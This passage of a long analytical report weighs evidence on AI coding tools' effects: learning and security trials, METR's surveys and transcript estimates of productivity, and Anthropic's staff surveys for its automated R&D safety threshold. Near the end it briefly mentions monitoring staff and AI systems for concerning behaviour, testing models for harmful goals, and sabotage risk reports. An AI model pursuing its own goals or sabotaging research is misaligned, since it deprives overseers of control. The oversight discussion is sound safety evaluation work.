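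Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without an assistant, but those who had one chose how to use it. Suppose half of all participants are curious and would score 90% without AI, while the other half are in a hurry and would score 40%. The control group then averages 65%, as it did in the trial. With AI, the curious half ask for explanations and score 69%, and the hurried half let the assistant do the work and score 33%. In the table, asking for explanations would seem to prevent any loss, because 69% is above the control average, but the curious half would have lost 21 points and the hurried half only seven. Nobody knows whether this happened, but it fits the published averages as well as the idea that asking for explanations protected people.

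Repeated requests to fix code could be a sign of poor understanding instead of its cause, because people who don't understand the library will get more errors and ask for more help with them. And the highest score in the table comes from two people.

Data from outside the laboratory suggest that similar AI use can go with different results in different people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among those on the rosters of elite competitions. The paper suggests that those competitions select people who use AI to add to their practice rather than to avoid it.

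To find out whether a way of using AI protects learning, researchers would have to assign it at random. They could give some people an assistant that only answers questions about concepts and others one that writes code. A less restrictive method is to make AI easier or harder to get. In a logic-puzzle experiment with tests before and after, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people used AI more when it was easier to get. Those who asked for AI did worse once it was gone, but they had again chosen to ask, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. Comparing everyone who had easier access with everyone who had harder access, whether or not they asked for AI, would avoid this problem if access had been assigned at random.

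### Understanding one's own program

Someone can know a library well and still not understand a program that an agent wrote with it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, the trial that gave 54 students either a coding agent or a restricted chatbot, the students answered 12 questions about the web page they had just made, without looking at the full code. They had to recognise which functions it contained, explain what short pieces of the code did, and predict the effect of changing them. The students with the agent scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than those with the chatbot (p < 0.002).

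Participants in one trial had not been told that they would be asked questions. Shen and Tamkin's participants knew about their quiz, so they had a reason to study the code even when the assistant could write it. The two trials therefore measured slightly different things: Shen and Tamkin's measured how much people learn when they expect a test, and the other measured how much they pick up when they only want to finish.

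Next, all the students had 20 minutes to add features to their own web page with only the restricted chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, although they should have done worse if poor understanding makes code harder to extend. The paper still concludes that agents don't prepare people to extend their code, because the result reverses after adjusting for the quality of each student's first version.

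That adjustment is risky because the agent affected the quality of the first version. Both weak and strong students produced good pages with the agent, but mainly strong students did with the chatbot. Comparing students with equally good first versions therefore means comparing agent users of all abilities with mostly strong chatbot users. The researchers also adjusted for a 12-question test of prior knowledge, but such a short test can't capture all differences in ability. Google's researchers avoided that risk by adjusting only for answers participants gave before they were randomly assigned to groups.

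The unadjusted results are more trustworthy. They suggest that students with the agent understood less, but that starting with better code compensated for this on a short extension. It is unclear whether it would still do so after months of changes.

In both trials, participants' reports of their learning agreed with the test results. Shen and Tamkin's control group reported learning more than the treatment group. In the other trial, students who used the agent rated their understanding as weaker, though they still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. So people who misjudge how much time AI saves them may still judge its other effects correctly.

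### Insecure code and confident programmers

Security flaws are harder to notice, because an insecure program can work perfectly until someone attacks it. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave participants five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C in which well-known security mistakes were possible. About two thirds of the participants, chosen at random, had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early language model for code, not the later coding agent of the same name. After exclusions, 33 people remained with AI and 14 without it, most of them students. Both groups could search the web and knew that the tasks were related to security.

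Two people graded every answer. On the encryption task, for example, they rated an answer secure if it contained no security mistakes, partially secure if it failed to check whether someone had tampered with the message, and insecure if it used a trivial cipher. Their agreement on security ranged from a kappa of 0.68 to 0.88 across tasks.

| Task | Fully secure answers with AI | Fully secure answers without AI |
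|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in C | 21% | 14% |

The abstract says that people with AI wrote "significantly less secure code". Their answers were secure less often on four of the five tasks, but the control group had only 14 people, so each one accounts for seven percentage points of that group's result. In the regressions that adjust for experience and training, AI's effect isn't statistically significant on any single task after the researchers' own correction for multiple tests. For all tasks together, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with AI (p = 0.056; confidence interval from 72% lower to 2% higher).

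One of the statistically significant comparisons may rest on a mistake. The text reports that 36% of people with AI and 7% of those without it wrote database code that an attacker could exploit by typing commands into an input field (p = 0.041). But the paper's results table gives 21% for the control group, which is three people instead of one. If the table is right, the p-value is about 0.3. The evidence is therefore weaker than the abstract suggests, though Codex probably did lead people to write less secure code, since it often suggested unsafe libraries and many participants accepted its answers without checking.

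After each task, participants rated how secure they thought their answer was. On all five tasks, people with AI gave higher ratings on average than those without it, although their answers were less secure on four of the tasks. Unlike estimates of time saved, these ratings were about actual answers, which an expert could grade.

Participants rated their confidence on a scale, while graders sorted the answers into security categories, so the results can show that confidence and security moved in opposite directions but not how overconfident anyone was. Some of the differences also come from very few people. Among participants who wrote insecure encryption, average confidence was 3.5 with AI and 2.0 without it, but the second figure comes from only two people. On the signing task, the only person with AI who had a secure answer rated their trust in the AI at 1.0, compared with an average of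 3.53 among the others.

The contrast with the learning trials may come from the feedback people get. Someone who can't explain a function notices this when asked to. But an easily broken cipher still encrypts and decrypts text correctly, so using it doesn't reveal the weakness. If so, self-reports deserve more weight when they are about failures people would notice themselves.

The percentages come from experiments with a model that nobody uses any more, and they varied between experiments even at the time. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) contrasts Perry and colleagues' result with an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, in which people writing C with an assistant introduced only 10% more security bugs. Perry and colleagues' own C task gave mixed results, so the choice of tasks may explain part of the difference. Researchers still run such experiments with newer tools,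 as in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey, suggests that checking is still a weak point. Only 25% of respondents said they read every line of AI-generated code thoroughly before running it, and 99% said they had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. The second figure doesn't show that AI makes such bugs more common, because nearly every programmer has also written one by hand and the survey has no control group. Respondents who said they read code carefully reported fewer such bugs. They may have had fewer, or people who think of themselves as careful may remember fewer mistakes. Researchers would have to grade the code to find out which.

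### How long to keep watching

Longer trials could detect any harms that appear later, but participants drop out over time, and events unrelated to the treatment can affect the results.

Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz minutes after the exercises, and 53 of the 58 people they had invited completed everything. Anthropic acknowledges that such a test may not predict long-term skill. If the researchers had repeated the quiz six months later and a third of the participants had returned, about nine from each group, the margin of error would have grown from about 12 percentage points to about 20. That would have been too wide to distinguish even the original 15-point gap from chance. Those who returned might also have been the ones who had kept using Trio, and many in the control group would by then have used AI to learn more about it.

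*Echoes of AI* avoided a long wait by passing the code straight to a successor, but only 75 of the 225 intended successors submitted a working solution. If frustrating code made successors more likely to give up, their absence from the results could have made that code look easier to extend than it was. There is little sign that this happened. The researchers invited about three successors for each program, which implies that roughly 34% of those given AI-assisted code finished, compared with 32% of the others. But similar completion rates don't guarantee that the same kinds of people gave up in both groups.

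Records of real projects cover much longer periods than trials, since no one has to stay enrolled. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found that quality problems in AI-generated code often persist in working software projects. *Echoes of AI* cites a study of 806 open-source projects in which developers produced code faster after adopting Cursor, but the code's complexity and the number of automatic warnings about it also rose substantially. The projects that adopted Cursor chose to do so, so the tool may not have caused all of these changes. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in research on learning. Experiments can measure whether people acquire a skill, but only on a small scale, while AI companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they have learned.

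Researchers could combine random assignment with long-term records to study code, though not skills. METR's trials randomly assigned tasks in open-source projects, whose histories show who later changed each line and why. Two years after the tasks were finished, researchers could count how often developers had to fix or rewrite the code from each condition. Participants would not have to return, so dropouts would not affect the counts. The counts would still be noisy, because serious bugs are rare and a few hundred tasks may produce only a handful. Developers may also have removed some of the code for unrelated reasons. But because the tasks were randomly assigned beforehand, both conditions would be equally exposed to these problems.

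## Estimating the effect without a control group, from surveys and transcripts

As developers became less willing to work without AI, experiments became more expensive, and METR began trying methods that need no control group. In early 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers and analysed transcripts of its own staff's coding sessions. Both methods estimate how long the work would have taken without AI instead of measuring it. The survey respondents made this estimate themselves, and a language model made it for the coding sessions.

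### The ten-hour dashboard

Suppose a developer normally works eight hours a day on tasks that AI does not speed up. One day, the developer spends seven hours on those tasks and one hour getting an agent to build a dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. Without AI, that day's work would have taken 17 hours, so the speedup is 17 ÷ 8, or about 2.1x.

But nobody would have built the dashboard by hand. Without AI, the developer would have spent the eighth hour on usual work. If the dashboard is worth as much as 1.5 hours of usual work, the day is worth 8.5 hours of usual work instead of eight, and the value gain is 1.06x. If the dashboard would have taken 100 hours by hand, the speed gain rises to 13x, although the team gets the same benefit.

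METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that with such tasks the speed gain can overstate the value gain by any factor. One of the two researchers began building personal apps when a model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would once have taken months, but he had built almost none before, which suggests they were not worth much to him.

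People's choices give some information about value. Nobody built the dashboard when it would have taken ten hours, but the developer built it when it took one, so it was presumably worth at least one hour of usual work and less than ten. The value gain therefore lies between 1x and 2.1x.

METR (2026) turns this reasoning into a general rule:

speed gain on old tasks ≤ value gain ≤ speed gain on new tasks

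Old tasks are what people would do in a day without AI, and new tasks are what they choose to do once they have it. In METR's example, an engineer without AI writes four documents and four pull requests in eight hours, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer switches to four documents and eight pull requests.

With AI, the old day's work would take six hours, so in eight hours the engineer could do a third more of everything. The engineer preferred a different mixture, so the value gain is at least 1.33x. Without AI, the new day's work would take 12 hours, so the engineer could have done two thirds of it in eight. The engineer preferred the old mixture when working without AI, so the old day was worth at least two thirds of the new one, and the value gain is at most 1.5x. If AI made pull requests five times as fast, the limits in a similar example would be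 1.67x and 3x, so the range gets wider and less useful as AI improves.

The rule assumes that doing a third more of everything is worth a third more, and that people know how much AI helps and choose their work accordingly. If the developer built the dashboard for fun and it is worth only half an hour of usual work, the value gain is 0.94x, below the lower limit. METR acknowledges that people act on the gains they perceive, and the developers in its 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up, although the trial measured a slowdown.

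### Three ways of asking about value

METR ran the survey from February to April 2026. Respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had programmed for 12 years and had used coding agents for seven months. The median speed gain they reported was 3x. METR also asked about value in three ways:

- **Months:** How many months would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
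- **Copies:** If your team had to replace you with people just like you, but without AI, how many would it need?
- **Fraction:** What fraction of the value of your work would you have delivered without AI?

The median gains ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. Someone who would have needed two months without AI should also say that one month without it would have yielded about half the value. METR worded the fraction question with this in mind, but the answers about months and fractions differed noticeably. METR also expected slightly higher answers to the question about copies, because two people who share a job lose time coordinating, but those answers were not clearly higher.

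The medians differ because respondents gave different answers to nearly the same question. Converting fractions into multiples doesn't explain the mismatch, since it would distort an average but leave the middle respondent in the middle. A gain of 1.4x means that respondents would have delivered about 70% of the value without AI, and a gain of 2x means half. Few people can tell these apart when imagining a month without AI.

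Changing a question's wording can move the result almost as much as a year of reported progress. METR asked one of the value questions about three dates, and the median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027.

The unit a survey asks for also seems to affect the answers. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analyses a survey that asked staff at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, how many hours AI had saved them in the past week. The median answer from technical staff about coding agents was ten hours. In a 40-hour week this is a speed gain of 1.25x, because the work would otherwise have taken 50 hours. A gain of 3x over the whole week would mean 80 hours saved. The two surveys reached different people, and some of METR's respondents may have thought only of the tasks they use AI for. Still, it is hard to believe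 that METR's respondents saved eight times as many hours, and some might have given a lower figure if asked to count hours.

METR expected an even larger gap between speed and value than respondents reported. It calculates that someone who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI has a speed gain of 3.9x, even if AI helps with nothing else. The smaller gap could mean that few respondents do much work of this kind. Respondents may also have answered both questions partly from the same general impression of AI.

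The JetBrains survey suggests that such work is common. It asked staff to describe work they had done only because the agent existed, and one respondent mentioned a problem "that would otherwise take weeks so we would never have picked it up". Counting those weeks as time saved is correct about speed but misleading about value. When asked what kind of value the week's tasks had created, 59% named experiments and learning that had not yet produced anything tangible. Some of that may prove useful later, which a question about the past week can't capture.

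The question about hours also left out the time that other people lose. Agarwal and colleagues report that 55% of respondents had handled material from coworkers that they suspected AI had written, and that it took up an average of 1.6 hours of their week.

### Who answered, and who claimed the most

METR found its respondents through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts. It paid about 70% of them an average of $200. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part.

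With such a low response rate, a small minority can dominate the results. Suppose METR emails 10,000 developers and 500 of them are enthusiastic about AI. If 20% of the enthusiasts and 1% of the others respond, the overall response rate is about 2%, but enthusiasts make up about half of the replies. METR recognises that people with unusual views on AI may have been more likely to finish the survey. It can't correct for this because it has no measurements from those who ignored the email.

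METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group. They knew about the overestimates in METR's 2025 trial, which may have made their answers more accurate or led them to correct too far. METR considers the first slightly more likely. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or be less free to switch to work that AI helps with more.

Differences in response rates could also explain why METR's staff reported lower gains. Staff were far more likely to respond than the people METR emailed, so their answers come from both sceptics and enthusiasts. If mostly enthusiasts replied to the emails, staff would report lower gains even if they judged AI's effect no more accurately than anyone else. Comparing staff with other groups can't separate these explanations, because METR did not measure how much AI actually helped anyone in the survey.

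METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described agents doing work that did not fit METR's sense of what agents can do. One respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. The remaining two gave too little detail to judge.

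This inspection is useful because it compares claims with something outside the survey. But valuable work can stay inside a company, where the inspection could miss it, and METR notes that such a review leaves much room for the researchers' own bias. The researchers examined only very high claims, so they could find exaggeration but not people who underestimated their gains. The inspection is also weak evidence about the median, which would hardly change if all seven had answered 3x instead.

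### Consistent answers can still be wrong

METR built checks into the survey and gave respondents points for suspicious answers, such as working hours that added up to far more than 100% of their time, or value gains that differed widely between questions. It removed the ten of 359 respondents who had more than five points, leaving 349. Only about a third of respondents had no suspicious answers.

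The threshold for excluding respondents was lenient. A respondent whose answer about months implied a gain four times as large as their answer about fractions received two points for the inconsistency, and was kept unless other answers added at least four more. METR describes the responses as broadly consistent, with moderate correlations between the value questions. This rules out the worst possibility, that most people were clicking at random. Changing the threshold can shift the median speed gain but hardly affects the other main results.

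But people can give consistent answers and all be wrong in the same way. METR points out that the 1.3x that survey respondents remembered for March 2025 matches what developers in its trial believed at the time, although the trial found that those developers worked at only 0.84x their normal speed when using AI. The survey respondents were different people and may have gained more, but the match with the developers' beliefs is not evidence that they did.

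Surveys can also disagree about the direction of change. METR's respondents reported that their gains had grown over the past year. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said that AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% between 2025 and 2026. AI tools improved over that year, so a real fall of this size seems unlikely. Developers may have become more sceptical, or may no longer remember well how long tasks took without AI. METR asked people to recall the previous year, and people who know that the tools have improved will probably report that their gains have grown.

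METR tried to compare what respondents said about AI with what they would give up to keep it. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. This seems roughly in line with a large gain, but METR considers it weak evidence. A language model estimated the salaries from employers and locations, some respondents offered more than their whole salary, and an employee's extra output mostly benefits the employer. The question was also hypothetical. METR suggests that a future survey could actually take AI away from some respondents for a month, which would give them a reason to answer carefully.

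### A language model estimates the missing time

Amy Deng at METR started from records instead of memories. She collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions, which seven technical staff had produced in January 2026. For each person and day she calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ estimated time with AI

To estimate the time with AI, she divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person had typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was using several agents. This method avoids relying on memory, but it credits only ten minutes to a developer who types one message and then reads code for half an hour. It also credits ten minutes to someone who types a message and leaves for lunch, which may be too much.

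OpenAI's GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful results without AI. It worked from transcripts that an older model had shortened while keeping the code changes. Deng told GPT-5 to count failed and abandoned requests as zero, along with work that exists only because of the agent, such as configuring it or fixing its trivial bugs.

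The factors ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, allowing for how much each person's results varied from day to day. The last column below is a rough calculation of each person's factor times their hours.

| Person | Time savings factor | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Implied hours of work by hand per active day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6x | 11.3 | 132 |
| B | 6.3x | 4.1 | 26 |
| C | 5.1x | 3.9 | 20 |
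| D | 3.9x | 2.0 | 8 |
| E | 3.3x | 3.0 | 10 |
| F | 3.2x | 3.2 | 10 |
| G | 2.1x | 1.3 | 3 |

Person A was active on 26 days, which implies that A did in a month what would have taken about 3,400 hours by hand, or nearly two years of full-time work. A typically ran more than two agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.1 and 1.5. One of A's sessions had a factor of 196x. In that session, A sent two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 software tools, a job that GPT-5 estimated would take 785 minutes by hand. Dividing 785 by 196 gives four minutes of A's time, hardly enough to read the results. Also, probably no one would have evaluated all 23 tools by hand.

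Deng compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 estimates by METR staff. Four people estimated 26 of their own sessions, and one person estimated another eight from the resulting pull requests and issues. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the staff estimates, and usually higher. The correlation between the two sets was 0.83 on a log scale.

This check compares one set of estimates with another, because the staff had not done the work by hand either. Deng notes that 0.83 is higher than the 0.67 that human developers achieved in an earlier Anthropic test. But those developers were predicting times that someone later recorded, which is harder than agreeing with a colleague's guess. An error of a factor of two to three would also change the results a great deal. If GPT-5's estimates for person D were double the true times, the gain would be about 2x instead of 3.9x.

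### Why 4x on half the day is 2.5x at most

Deng calls the time savings factor a soft upper bound on how much AI raises a person's productivity. One reason is that most of her colleagues spend only part of the day with Claude Code. Take a researcher who spends four hours coding with it at a factor of 4x and four hours in meetings:

(4 hours × 4 + 4 hours × 1) ÷ 8 hours = 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5x

For person G, with a factor of 2.1x for 1.3 hours of an eight-hour day, the same calculation gives only about 1.2x.

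The 2.5x is a speed gain on new tasks. If the researcher also spent half the day coding before having AI, the old eight-hour day's work would now take five hours, one of coding and four of meetings. The speed gain on old tasks is therefore 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6x. By METR's rule, the value gain is between 1.6x and 2.5x.

Task substitution, the shift towards work that AI has made quicker, lowers the value gain below 2.5x. One staff member judged that three and a half of eight pull requests would not have existed without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time to do the work by hand. In Anthropic's survey of its own employees, they said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. If 47% of the researcher's 16 hours of coding were worth nothing, the overall gain would fall from 2.5x to about 1.6x. The work is presumably worth something, so the true gain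 would be higher, but transcripts don't show whether anyone needed the result.

GPT-5 probably also overestimated how long the tasks would have taken without AI. Its estimates were for a generic experienced engineer, while METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in. It tended to count a task as successful when the user left without complaining, and because it processed each transcript separately, it could miss a later session that undid the work. When Deng asked several colleagues at the end of the day how many times faster Claude Code had made them, they all gave answers below the model's central estimate.

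The overall speed gain could exceed the bound because the transcripts leave out other uses of AI. If the researcher instead spent two of the four meeting hours reading and writing with a chatbot, at a 10x speedup, the overall gain would be 4.75x, higher than the 4x for coding. Deng thinks this is unlikely for her colleagues.

### Working backwards from the amount of code

Kwa (2026), also at METR, avoids estimating time altogether and asks how much more value people must be producing if they produce much more code. The simplest version of the calculation is

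value gain = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

The formula assumes that coding and other work are both necessary and that AI speeds up only the coding. For the researcher above, with four times as much code and half the day spent coding, the gain is √4, or 2x, which lies between the limits of 1.6x and 2.5x. Kwa applies the formula to Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. If they used to spend half their time coding, the gain is √8, or 2.8x.

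This method doesn't require developers to remember working without AI, but it assumes that a line of code represents as much output with AI as without it. Kwa roughly estimates from METR's 2025 trial that developers wrote 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the extra lines add nothing, the eightfold increase in code shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the estimated gain falls to 2.1x. Much of the new code may also be barely useful. One of Kwa's examples from METR is redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Kwa still thinks that coding agents probably multiply the output of Anthropic's researchers by about 2.5, but others at METR disagree.

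### What would calibrate the estimates

Models' time estimates can be consistent, both across prompts and between models, without being accurate. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which introduced the formula that Deng used, found that Claude's estimates correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 across different wordings of the request. For 1,000 software tasks, however, its estimates correlated at only 0.46 with the times developers had recorded. Claude saw only the title and description of each task, so a model that reads a whole transcript may do better.

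Estimates can also correlate highly and still be wrong in scale. Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to 7,524 pull requests for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using three models from different companies to estimate how long the work would take by hand. The models' estimates had correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, yet for the typical pull request the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. If a developer needed four hours with AI, an estimate of four hours by hand implies that AI saved no time, while an estimate of ten implies a 2.5x speedup. Such estimates are better suited to tracking changes over time, as long as the model and the kind of work stay the same.

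Deng proposes checking the transcript method against a trial that randomly assigns tasks to allow or disallow AI. The model would estimate how long the AI-allowed tasks would have taken without AI, and researchers would compare its average estimate with the average time the AI-disallowed tasks took. If the model's average is three hours and the measured average is two, researchers could divide the model's later estimates by 1.5.

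Researchers could correct survey answers in the same way by questioning the participants. METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that surveyed people about a quantity and also measured that quantity for the same people, although GitHub's 2022 trial came close. Because participants in these two trials erred in opposite directions, researchers would need to repeat the calibration for new tools and new groups of people.

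Calibration also covers only tasks that developers are willing to do by hand. A correction derived from two-hour bug fixes may not hold for a job that a model estimates at 80 hours, and jobs of that size can account for much of the apparent gain. The proposal in *we need to get serious about uplift studies* has the same weakness. It would time engineers using AI on set tasks after someone has estimated how long each would take by hand, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter. Setting the tasks in advance prevents substitution, but if the interpreter would actually take 40 hours, the reported speedup is double the true one.

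METR's pilot with two Anthropic models allows a partial test of a model's time estimates without anyone having to work without AI. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight. Since the two results are equally good, a model that estimates time well should give the same figure for how long each would have taken by hand. A higher figure for the eight-hour transcripts would show that the estimate reflects the length of the session instead of the result. A model that doubles every estimate would still pass this test, and only recorded times from people working without AI could reveal that error.

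## Staff surveys and interviews as evidence for a safety threshold

Employers who ask developers how much AI speeds them up mostly want to know whether the tools are worth their price. Anthropic has also used its staff's answers to help judge whether a model has crossed a threshold in its safety policy. That threshold is a factor of two, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is too inaccurate for Anthropic's purpose, though it is good enough for an employer whose licences cost far less than the value of the time they save.

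### The threshold in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company intends to manage catastrophic risks as its models improve. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and includes a threshold for automated research and development (R&D). Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would at the baseline rate. Several conditions apply to the doubling:

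- Anthropic observes it or expects it.
- The baseline is both the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- The trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

The policy therefore contains a counterfactual question about a whole company, and nobody can observe Anthropic in 2026 without Claude.

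The doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April, after an earlier wording that could be read either way. Progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments, so doubling researchers' productivity doesn't double the pace of progress. Staff reports of a 2x productivity gain therefore don't mean that Anthropic has reached the threshold.

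Once the safety threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for concerning behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans to test its models systematically for harmful goals and to have outsiders review reports on its progress. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

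Earlier versions of the policy set a lower threshold. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post on the October 2024 version, quotes a threshold that a model could cross by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. This threshold still applied when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is why the company asked its staff about entry-level researchers. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

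### From 16 people to 130

In 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 about how Claude was changing their work. Respondents estimated, for example, that they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. Such answers don't measure how fast AI is progressing.

Anthropic relied more on surveys as its models began to score so high on its tests of research ability that the tests could no longer rule out much. With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. It surveyed fewer than 20 people for each of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and 130 for the later Mythos.

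| Model | People asked | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Own productivity with AI | Median 2x, mean over 3x |
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | Whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | 15 thought it unlikely (some only after follow-up), one gave no direct answer |
| Mythos | 130 | Own productivity with AI | About 4x |
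| Internal models, autumn 2026 | Unknown, informal reports | Own productivity with AI | About 12x |

The answers in the first row come from *wunan's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and those in the last row come from *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its work on Anthropic.

The 2x, 4x and 12x figures don't establish a trend. Heavy users probably gain more than the average employee, or at least believe they do, so the Opus 4.5 figure may be higher than a poll of 130 people would have found. The Opus 4.5 mean is also far above the median, which implies that a few people claimed very large gains. It is unclear how many people the 12x figure represents or what they were asked.

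Even a careful poll doesn't settle what a reported multiple means. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, suggests a strict reading of the 4x. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between having its current AI and having technical staff who worked without AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considers such a gain very unlikely. Kwa's models of the company's code output all put the gain from coding agents above 2x, but that lower limit can't confirm a gain of 4x. An employee could honestly report 4x for the tasks that Claude helps with while the strict figure is much lower, just as METR's survey respondents reported larger gains in speed than in value.

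### The February survey

In its survey about Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The survey did not use productivity multiples. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on the staff's answers to conclude that the model could not automate AI research. The company treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D in any field to be very low.

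METR reviewed this argument with access to the survey questions. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) finds that the survey provides little evidence about the overall level of risk.

One significant problem was that the lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have produced the same result as if all had thought it was 1%, even though a 40% chance of crossing a safety threshold is not a very low risk. METR recommends adding an option below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

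METR considers the small sample a minor problem. If 15 staff members drawn at random all give the same answer, up to about 18% of all staff could still disagree, at the 95% confidence level. More respondents would narrow that range, but their answers would be just as coarse.

Five of the 16 respondents initially chose an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic's follow-up with them is more troubling. Anthropic wrote that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR thinks people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, though the summaries it saw gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure here.

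Selective checking biases a result even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose 100 people answer, 20 of them really think the chance is at least 50%, and one person in five ticks the wrong box. Then 32 people will choose the higher answer, half of them by mistake. If the company contacts only those 32, it will correct 16 mistakes. But it will miss the four people who chose the lower answer by mistake, so it will count 16 people instead of 20. Contacting everyone, or a random sample from each group, would remove this bias.

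One of the five participants never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

The survey's wording may also have influenced people's answers. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the next level of its safeguards, and opened it by telling staff that their answers were one of its main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considers these issues minor, but they all push towards answers that make the model look less capable.

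METR rates its last objection to the survey as significant. Based on its own trials, it doubts that people accurately estimate AI's effect on their work. The developers in its 2025 trial overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff did the same, they would be too quick to think a model could replace a colleague, and their "unlikely" would be more reassuring than it looks. But the February question required a forecast about tools that did not exist yet, for a model some respondents may hardly have used. An error in estimating one's own speed doesn't reliably show whether that forecast would be too high or too low.

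The question also did not cover one way AI could become dangerous. METR points out that AI might carry out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still choose the research direction. Progress could then speed up enormously without any model fully replacing a researcher, and every respondent could still truthfully answer "unlikely".

### What Anthropic replied

Anthropic told METR that the respondent who gave no direct answer "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and to add the word "modest", which the risk report had left out when describing the improvements to the model's tools. On that basis, METR dropped two objections in an updated review but kept its criticisms of the answer options, the framing and the calibration.

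Anthropic had already conceded part of this argument in February, when it wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, instead of relying on those assessments alone.

METR agreed in the end that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence. Its own tests had shown limits to the model's abilities, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating an important scientific field. Anthropic did not have this experience when it released the model. Information Anthropic shared privately, including benchmark results and examples of the model's mistakes, also reassured METR somewhat. METR recommended that Anthropic track earlier signs of acceleration, such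 as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power.

### A factor of 1.97

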